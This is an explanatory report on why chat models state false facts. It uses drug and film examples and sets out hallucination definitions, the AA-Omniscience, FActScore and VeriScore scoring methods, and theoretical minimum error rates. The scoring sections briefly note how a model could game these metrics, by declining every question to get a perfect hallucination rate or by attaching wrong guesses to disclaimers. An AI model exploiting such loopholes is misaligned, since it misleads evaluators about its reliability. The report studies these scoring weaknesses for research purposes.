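# False facts from instruction-tuned chat models outside the knowledge they are given, with evidence from medicine and film

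## What it means for a chat model to go beyond the knowledge it was given

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that takes in text and computes which word is likely to come next. Chat models write fluently on almost any subject, but they also produce false statements with the same tone and polish as true ones. Researchers usually call these hallucinations.

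The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in artificial environments where the testers controlled every fact. The leading models made almost no mistakes about information they could observe directly, but they still made mistakes about what they had to remember or predict.

False answers are a particular worry when a question goes beyond the knowledge a model was given. That phrase is ambiguous because a chat model gets its knowledge from more than one source.

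### How a chat model is made, and how it answers

Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. The model still picks up facts, because to predict the word after "the capital of France is", it has to store something about France in its weights. Its stored knowledge is what it can later produce from those weights alone, without being given a document.

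A pre-trained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. Instruction tuning trains it to answer instead. OpenAI's InstructGPT, now long replaced, set the pattern for this training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write example answers to requests, then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.

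Next, in preference training, contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings. The team then used another 31,000 prompts to adjust the chat model towards answers that the second model scored highly. Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion.

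Current pipelines have more steps. Olmo 3, a family of open models, goes through instruction tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after its pre-training phases (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the last two, direct preference optimization trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate scoring model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that scoring model with a fixed rule. The order of these steps varies. The developers of Apertus 1.5, one of the checkpoints examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), ran reinforcement learning before preference optimization.

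According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3's developers used 5.93 trillion tokens for pre-training proper and 45 billion, less than one percent as many, for instruction tuning and all later training. Most of what such a model can state about drugs or films must therefore come from pre-training.

The finished model writes its answer one token at a time. It takes in the developer's instructions, any documents, the user's question and the answer so far, and computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again. The model doesn't look anything up unless the developer has added a search tool. After the words "the score is by", a name is nearly certain to follow, and some name will have the highest probability whether or not the weights hold the right one.

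Randomness in how a model generates text can change its answer to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model asked to name the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions each time, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. NIST, the US standards agency, describes false content in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) as "a natural result" of a design that imitates the statistics of its training text.

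### Three limits

"The knowledge it was given" can mean the supplied text, the field the developers tuned the model for, or its stored knowledge.

The supplied text has the clearest boundary, because anyone can read it and check whether it contains an answer. It includes any documents, search results or instructions the model receives for the current conversation. Ouyang and colleagues used the term "closed-domain" for tasks, such as summarising, where the output should contain nothing that the input lacks. InstructGPT added outside information on 21% of those tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

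The tuned field, meaning the subjects and kinds of request in the tuning examples, has less clear boundaries. A model that a hospital has tuned on discharge letters leaves its field when somebody asks about tax. A model can still succeed outside its field. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise computer code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although their tuning data contained very little of either. They checked this informally and did not measure it, but it suggests that tuning teaches a general habit of answering, which would presumably carry over to subjects on which the weights hold very little information.

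Stored knowledge is the hardest of the three to locate because nobody can read a fact off the weights. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a working definition that treats a fact as the set of all question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express it. The weights hold the fact if, for at least one of those pairs, the model gives the right answer a probability P(a | q) above some threshold. The knowledge is independent of wording if the right answer clears the threshold for every phrasing the testers try. Some facts clear it for one phrasing but not another, so a single failed question cannot prove that the fact is missing.

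Dates complicate this further. The survey reports that Llama 2, released in 2023 and trained on text up to 2022, tended to answer with information from years such as 2019.

### The drug leaflet and the cast list

Suppose a pharmacy's chat assistant is given only a leaflet on the blood thinner warfarin, which covers the dose and side effects but does not mention ibuprofen. A patient asks whether the two drugs can be taken together. The question goes beyond the supplied text, but it is almost certainly within the model's stored knowledge, because many health pages warn that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. It is also within the field the model was tuned on if the company that built it tuned it on patients' questions, but not if the company tuned it on parcel deliveries.

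A patient could ask the same question about a drug that regulators approved after the model's training ended. The leaflet would have the same gap as the one for warfarin, but the model's weights would contain nothing to fill it. The wording of the question would not reveal this difference.

In a film example, suppose an assistant has the cast list of *Jaws*, which names only actors, and a user asks who wrote the score. The answer (John Williams) is outside the supplied text but well within the stored knowledge of any large model. For a student film whose composer is named on only one festival page, the answer is probably outside both. If the user pastes in that film's full credits, the answer is in the supplied text, even if the model's weights don't contain it. Now suppose developers tune a model only on medical conversations, and a user gives it the full credits of *Jaws* and asks for the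 composer. The question is outside the field the model was tuned on, but the answer is within both the supplied text and the model's stored knowledge.

### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it had the narrower meaning of output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on summarisation adopted the term, and as models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to cover false statements in general. An answer can therefore fail to match either the source the model was given or the facts about the world.

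Research on summarisation distinguishes two ways a summary can be unfaithful to its source, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and that may be true.

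*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the information that systems add to a source is true. For each of 500 BBC articles, three people marked every unsupported phrase in one-sentence summaries by four systems and the original journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one such phrase. Most of these phrases added information rather than contradicting the article, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. The systems were tiny by present standards, so the percentages don't apply to current models, but the distinction between unsupported and false information is still useful. In one example, a system described a London mayoral election as the 2016 election, which was correct, though the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions of that sort.

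Later papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) calls a detail intrinsic when the model invents it and the source omits it, which is close to the opposite of the older usage. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does much the same and keeps "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data. It is safer to say plainly whether an answer contradicts the source, adds to it, or is false in the world. Sometimes two of these apply at once.

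Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what it is supposed to be faithful to. Liu and colleagues use a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model that is given this passage and asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summarising would call that reply a hallucination, but those who study general question answering would not.

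Their remedy is to make every test state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. Claims rated "unknown" do not make it one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, instead class all unverifiable content as hallucination for the sake of a clear standard, though they concede that the matter is complex.

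From here on, "hallucination" means a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the source the model cites. The leaflet and cast list examples show how to classify answers under this definition.

| Answer | Measured against the supplied text | In the world | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robert Shaw played Hooper" (the cast list has him as Quint) | Contradicts it | False | Yes |
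| "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" | Adds to it | False | Yes |
| "According to the leaflet, ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" | Adds to it | True | Yes, because the leaflet contains no such warning |
| "The leaflet does not cover ibuprofen, but the combination raises the risk of bleeding" | Adds to it openly | True | No |
| "Robert Shaw played Quint" (a misprinted cast list has another actor) | Contradicts it | True | Only if the model presents it as what the list shows |

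This definition differs from the one in *HalluLens*, where Bang and colleagues measure hallucination against the input and the training data, and treat truth in the world as a separate matter, "factuality". If a model whose training ended in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games and answers Tokyo, they count a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer matches what the model learned. They do count it as a hallucination when a model describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

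Their distinction matters in practice because a model can avoid the bookstore error by declining to answer, but it needs new information to get the Olympics right. The distinction is hard to apply, though. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that researchers have generally not established whether the questions in well-known tests of stored knowledge can be answered from a given model's training text. An outsider can check an answer against real-world facts far more easily than against a training corpus that its owner may not publish. This report therefore counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination and treats the cause of each error as a separate question.

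### The case for "confabulation"

Some researchers would drop the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, observe that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for invented details that the speaker does not recognise as wrong. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree, and think "hallucination" better suits speech-recognition software that inserts words nobody spoke. NIST has also adopted "confabulation", and notes that some commenters object that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines.

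The objection to "hallucination" is fair, but "confabulation" has problems too. It is also borrowed from descriptions of human patients, and its users disagree about what it covers. NIST includes output that contradicts the prompt. De Boer and colleagues exclude errors that a model has copied from its training data. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, like the changing answers on sotorasib. Smith and colleagues themselves list a further drawback, which is that fewer people understand the term. "Hallucination" has the advantage that most of the research uses it.

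### Why films and medicine

The most obvious difference between the two fields is that an error in medicine can do far more harm than one in film, such as naming the wrong composer. In NIST's example, a wrong summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

Medicine and film also differ in how settled the facts are. A film's on-screen credits show who worked on it, and people only occasionally dispute them, for example over who really wrote the script. Medical answers often depend on the dose, the patient's other conditions and the year of the guideline. Liu and colleagues note that models in healthcare have to draw on implicit knowledge of the field rather than on a single authoritative source. Someone has to decide which medical answers are false before counting them, and doctors may disagree.

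Coverage in training text is the least clear of the differences between medicine and film. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* describes models that have learned mainly from broad public text and lack detail in specialised fields, including medicine. Coverage of films is probably more uneven than thin, since a famous film has thousands of reviews and listings that repeat the same names, while an obscure one may have a single page. Film questions therefore make it fairly easy to test whether rarity alone produces errors, and there is little dispute over the right answers.

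Films and medicine differ in all these respects at once, so a gap between a model's results in the two fields can't be traced to any one difference. A failure that occurs in both fields is more informative because it is unlikely to be specific to either subject.

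## How factual errors and abstentions are scored

Tests of stored knowledge usually use short questions with one right answer and compare each reply with a reference. A model may answer correctly or incorrectly, decline to answer, or give an answer that is accurate but too vague. If a test counts only right answers, guessing is a better policy than declining, because a guess is sometimes right and a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer. Developers therefore need scores that distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance.

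### Three scores from the same answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: health, law, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models answer closed-book, without documents or search tools. They are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to get the answer wrong.

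A second model, the grader, sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three scores are:

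- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't get right. Because it excludes correct answers, it differs from the chance that any given answer is wrong, though people easily confuse the two.

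The published 2025 figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro show how large the difference can be. Its accuracy was 54% and its hallucination rate was 88%. It gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 5 or 6%. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, which matches the reported net score of 13, allowing for rounding.

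The same calculation applies to other models from that year. The accuracy and hallucination rates below come from Jackson and colleagues, except those for Gemini 3 Pro and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, which comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The two columns on wrong answers and the last three net scores are calculated from these rates.

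| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of replies that were clearly right or wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 43% | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | about −10 |

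Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but both models' definite answers were wrong a little more than half the time. Haiku's rate was low because it often declined to answer, and it gave far fewer right answers as well as far fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest hallucination rate of the five models, but its definite answers were the most likely to be right.

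These percentages don't apply to everyday questions, because the test's developers wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them. For instance, it rewrote "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because the first wording had several right answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might favour models related to GPT-5, and that the questions are all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources.

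### The price of a wrong answer

The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above one half. If the penalty for a wrong answer were k points instead, the break-even chance would be k / (1 + k), which is one-third for a penalty of half a point and 90% for a penalty of nine points.

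Choosing k means judging how much harm an error does. A penalty of half a point might suit questions about who composed a film's score, while nine points might suit questions about drug doses. Jackson and colleagues consider a half-point penalty for a future version, under which a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25 instead of zero. Their instructions to the models state that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better, so they don't establish whether a model with a 60% chance of being right should answer.

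### Perfect scores for saying nothing

If a model declined all 6,000 questions, c, p and i would be zero and a would be 6,000, so its hallucination rate would be 0 / 6,000, a perfect score. Its net score would also be zero, which in 2025 would have ranked this useless model fourth of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings for September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The next lowest rate was 12%. Accuracy on this test generally rises with a model's size, so a model this small is very unlikely to have answered most of the questions correctly. It almost certainly declined to answer nearly all of them, so it rarely gave false answers but is not of much use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on net score at the time,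 with 44.

A low hallucination rate is therefore informative only alongside an accuracy figure. Artificial Analysis now uses both in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. This only partly solves the problem, because a model that declined every question would still get the full 5 points for its hallucination rate. With its 2025 figures, GPT-5 would get slightly less in total, with 3.9 points for accuracy and about 1 for its hallucination rate.

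### The standings in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. As of 1 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

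Under these formulas, Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 got more right, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means that 22% of its replies were wrong, so its hallucination rate was around 69%. Argon's accuracy can't have been above about 48%, or its net score would have exceeded Fable's. Argon had a very low hallucination rate but also declined many questions, though presumably far fewer than MiniCPM5-1B did.

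These scores aren't comparable with those from the original test. Version 1.1 leaves out "saturated" questions, which models had come to answer too easily, and most models score lower as a result. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200 has a net score of 40. If the testers delete 300 of the questions it got right, its net score on the remaining 700 falls to 14, although the model hasn't changed. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because correct answers aren't part of that formula. In practice, a weaker model would have got some of the deleted questions wrong, so its hallucination rate would change too.

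No fixed correction can convert one version's scores to the other's. Fable 5.1, at its maximum setting, rose from 43 on the original test in September to 46 on version 1.1, against the general trend. The difference between Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 and Gemini 3 Pro's 13 therefore doesn't measure a year's progress, though some improvement is very likely.

Results for health alone are harder to find. Grok 4 led the health questions at the 2025 launch, although Claude 4.1 Opus led overall. The paper and the later standings present results by field as a colour chart of net scores, scaled separately within each field from the worst model to the best. The chart ranks models on health but does not show how often each one gives a wrong medical answer. The company published 600 questions with the original test, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this sample is too small to give reliable results for a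 single field.

### Scoring long answers

Chat models more often reply with several paragraphs than with a single number, and a long reply can be mostly right. FActScore, introduced by Sewon Min and colleagues in 2023, scores such replies claim by claim. A language model first splits the reply into short claims that each contain one fact. For each claim, the method then finds relevant passages in a trusted source, which was Wikipedia in the original work on biographies. A person or another model judges whether those passages support the claim. The score is the fraction of claims in a reply that are supported, averaged over the replies. Questions that the model declined to answer are left out of the average.

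Suppose a model writes a paragraph about *Jaws* that splits into these ten claims:

1. Steven Spielberg directed it.
2. It came out in 1975.
3. Peter Benchley wrote the novel behind it.
4. John Williams wrote the score.
5. Verna Fields edited it.
6. Roy Scheider played Brody.
7. Robert Shaw played Quint.
8. Richard Dreyfuss played Hooper.
9. It won four Academy Awards.
10. The crew filmed it in Maine.

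The first eight of the paragraph's ten claims are true. The last two are false, since *Jaws* won three Academy Awards and was filmed in Massachusetts. The paragraph's FActScore is therefore 8/10, or 80%. A model that wrote only "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, which came out in 1975" would get 100%, so a developer could raise the score by making answers shorter.

VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) addresses this by also measuring coverage. If S of an answer's n claims are supported, its precision is P = S / n, as before. Its coverage is R = S / K, capped at 1, where K is the number of supported claims expected in a full answer. VeriScore sets K from the typical number of claims in answers of that kind. The final score is 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. VeriScore also searches the web instead of a single encyclopedia, and it scores only claims that evidence could settle,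 which excludes opinions and advice.

With K set at 16 for this example, the paragraph about *Jaws* compares with a shorter and a longer answer as follows.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| The paragraph | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A full page | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The one-sentence answer now ranks last, and the full page ranks first even though it contains four false statements, twice as many as the paragraph. The right order depends on what the reader wants. Coverage also measures only how many supported claims an answer has, so an answer could reach full coverage without mentioning the one fact the user asked for.

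Neither method accounts for how much a claim matters. If an answer makes ten statements about warfarin and one is false, its precision is 90%, whether the false statement is that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin or gives the wrong year for when the drug came on the market.

### Where claim splitting goes wrong

The number of claims in a text depends on who or what splits it. Claim 9 could be split into a true claim that *Jaws* won Academy Awards and a false one that it won four. Claim 10 could be split into a true claim that the crew filmed in New England and a false one that they filmed in Maine. The paragraph would then have ten supported claims out of twelve, and its score would rise from 80% to 83% even though the text had not changed. Scores from different splitters are therefore not strictly comparable, even if the rest of the test is the same.

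Splitting can also remove the words that made a statement true. "Patients with kidney disease should take half the dose" is good advice for some drugs, but if the splitter reduces it to "patients should take half the dose", the advice becomes dangerous and a judge would mark a correct answer as wrong. Unresolved pronouns cause similar trouble, because a search for evidence that "it won three Academy Awards" might turn up a different film.

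Splitting an answer into separate claims can hide an error. If an answer states that a patient's bleeding stopped because she took ibuprofen, splitting it might produce the claims that she took ibuprofen and that the bleeding stopped. Her records could support both claims, but neither includes the causal link, which is the answer's mistake.

### Errors by model judges

After the claims are separated, a judge assesses each one. A judge that relies on evidence is limited by the quality of that evidence. If Wikipedia has no entry for a student film, the judge will find no support for the correct composer's name, and FActScore will count that name the same as a wrong one. A judge that relies on its own stored knowledge may accept a false claim that it would have made itself.

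Grading errors can occur even when short answers are compared with a reference. Jackson and colleagues instructed their grader that a numerical answer must agree with the reference to its last significant figure. In one of their examples, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference is 100 million. In another, "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the reference is 28, because it is more detailed than the reference. In a third, a height of "1.75" counts as correct although the reference is 1.73 metres. A grader could follow these instructions carefully and still put two equally good answers into different groups.

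Hedged answers are also awkward to score. One example in the instructions is a question about who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The reply states that the model doesn't know, then adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the reference answer, but the grader has to record an abstention. By the same rule, a model could presumably attach a wrong guess to every disclaimer without being marked wrong, though a user might well remember the guess and forget the disclaimer.

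Jackson and colleagues tried four models as graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed most with human graders. The grader can still affect the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its Intelligence Index in August 2026, scores rose slightly, which the company attributed to more robust grading.

Small grading errors matter more as models improve. A model that answers 590 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 50 wrong and declines 360 has a true hallucination rate of 50/410, or 12.2%. This is roughly the pattern implied for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of the correct answers, 12 more answers are counted as wrong and the rate rises to 62/422, or 14.7%. That 2.5-point increase is close to the three-point gap between second and third place on the November list. For a model like Gemini 3 Pro, with about 400 wrong answers, the same grader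 would change the rate by less than half a point.

Using several judges helps with some of these errors. Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in its test of long office projects, to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family of models. A test on medical records takes the majority verdict of three judges. But a majority vote can't correct a factual error that all three make, which is a real possibility for models trained on much the same web text.

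### Asking the same question again

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience only once for each model. Jackson and colleagues justified this by repeating the test ten times with a sample of models and finding that the net scores hardly varied. Stable net scores do not show that individual answers are stable, because over thousands of questions, changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right.

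Two models can both have 50% accuracy when one always answers the same half of the questions correctly and the other has an even chance on every question. If each question is asked four times, the first model answers half of them correctly all four times. The second does so on only about 6% of them (0.5 to the fourth power). The two models would score about the same on a single run, but a user who relies on them would soon notice the difference.

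*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 24 November 2026) gave 18 models 544 easy prompts, some of them with images. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. A model passes a family on the lenient score if it succeeds at least once in four tries. To pass on the strict score, it must succeed consistently across both repeated runs and variants.

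The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, and all five reached 100% on the lenient score. They averaged 85.8% on the strict score. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

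These figures suggest that the best models' mistakes are scattered. A model that failed the same 3% of families every time and no others would have a strict score of 97%. If each try instead had an independent 3% chance of failure, all four tries would succeed about 89% of the time, which is much closer to the observed score. The models could evidently solve every kind of task in the exam, but they didn't always do so.

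The exam is limited evidence about factual errors. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that had caused at least one of five models to fail in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions. 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks. The results don't show how often a model would change its answer about a drug or a film.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. They graded the repeated answers to 22 of these questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

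Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a few cases, and in one of these a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Some also presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations.

Consistency is not a reliable measure of accuracy, because answers can become outdated. If a chatbot gives the same figure for a benefit rate every day, its answer becomes wrong when the government changes the rate. When an answer does change, the software may have picked a different word at random, a web search may have returned different results, or the company may have updated the model overnight. Asking the same question every day shows that the answer changed, but finding the reason would require records that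 usually only the company has.

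## Why rare facts come out wrong

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. No rule predicts anyone's birthday, but large models seldom get Einstein's wrong, mainly because training text repeats it many times. Statistical theory links how often training text repeats a fact to how often models get it wrong, and a separate argument about test scores may explain why later training hasn't removed the errors.

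### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum error rate for models that have only gone through pre-training. It applies to "arbitrary" facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. The composer of a student film is also an arbitrary fact. Other facts are systematic, such as 17 being less than 252,395, because a model can learn the rule from other examples. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts. Many medical facts probably fall in between. For example, the danger of combining two drugs that both cause bleeding is partly predictable, though the year a regulator approved a drug is arbitrary.

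The proof starts by estimating how much the training text leaves out. The chance that a new document from the same source contains a fact absent from the training text is roughly the number of facts that appear exactly once in that text, divided by the number of training documents. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. If many facts appear only once in a sample, the sample probably leaves out many others.

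The proof then assumes that the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala use this to mean that if the model generates each statement in a group with the same probability, those statements appear in real text with that probability on average. The usual meaning is that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense has to produce unseen statements about as often as real text does. It can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the vastly more numerous false ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces are false.

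In the simplest version of the result, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the Good–Turing estimate, F is the number of facts of the relevant kind, H is the number of false statements of that kind, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if H and n are large enough.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text is free of errors, that each document contains at most one fact, and that documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes. They also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, although they prove weaker results without this last assumption. Real text breaks all of these assumptions. Errors in the text would presumably lead to more false statements, but Kalai and Vempala concede that other departures, such as several facts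 in one document, might lower the minimum.

In general, the minimum hallucination rate cannot be much higher than this. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude algorithm that memorises every fact it has seen and mixes in random unseen statements at the rate M. The algorithm is very nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most M.

### Writing an answer and judging one

The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It also covers errors of every kind, by comparing the task of writing an answer with the task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Half the answers in the judging test are valid ones from the training text, and half are random errors.

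Any language model can take the judging test. If E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, the tester counts an answer as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers and δ measures miscalibration. To find δ, the tester takes the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold, takes the same share for the training text, and subtracts one from the other. The result holds for any architecture, provided that the training text has no errors and the questions come up as often as they do in training.

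The factor of two comes from how the judging test is built. A model produces each wrong answer above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/E, but that answer makes up only 1/(2E) of the judging test. A model can also put valid answers below the threshold. Calibration then makes it produce low-probability answers about as often as they appear in the training text. Most of the low-probability answers it produces are wrong, because so few of the possible answers are valid.

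Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. With no clue, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its judging error is one-half. If "I don't know" doesn't count as a valid answer, the minimum generation error is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

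δ should be small after pre-training. If it were large, the model could predict the training text better by scaling all its above-threshold probabilities up or down, and training would make that change. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. For a tuned model, δ can be large, and the minimum may then fall to zero.

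### If a fifth of the birthdays appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum that again holds with a probability of at least 99%:

generation error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, and s is the share of them about people whose birthdays appear only once. They summarise the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower that figure. With perfect calibration, the minimum is about 18% for 100 million birthday statements and under 8% for one million. For ten thousand, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum.

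The share s is a fraction of statements, not of people. Suppose 20 million of the 100 million statements concern people who appear once, and the other 80 million concern 5 million people who appear 16 times each. Then s is 20%, although 80% of the 25 million people appear only once. If instead only a fifth of the 25 million people appeared once, s would be 5% and the minimum error would be about 3%.

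In the proof, the unavoidable errors are about people whose birthdays the text never gives. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how often such people come up. A model could therefore remember all 25 million birthdays perfectly and still have an error rate of about 20%.

The 20% is also an average over questions that mention people as often as the training text does. A user who asks only about celebrities would see far fewer errors, and one who asks about their neighbours would see far more. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not help much, because a calibrated model would give that reply only about as often as the text does. The figure does not apply to a chat model that developers have trained to decline to answer.

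### Does error rise with rarity in practice?

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory in simulations. According to the summary in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), they varied how much of the training data was novel, and hallucination changed as Kalai and Vempala had predicted. But the size of the effect varied considerably with the kind of model, its capacity and the data, so Miao and Kearns could not turn the minimum into an exact formula and claim only a qualitative relation.

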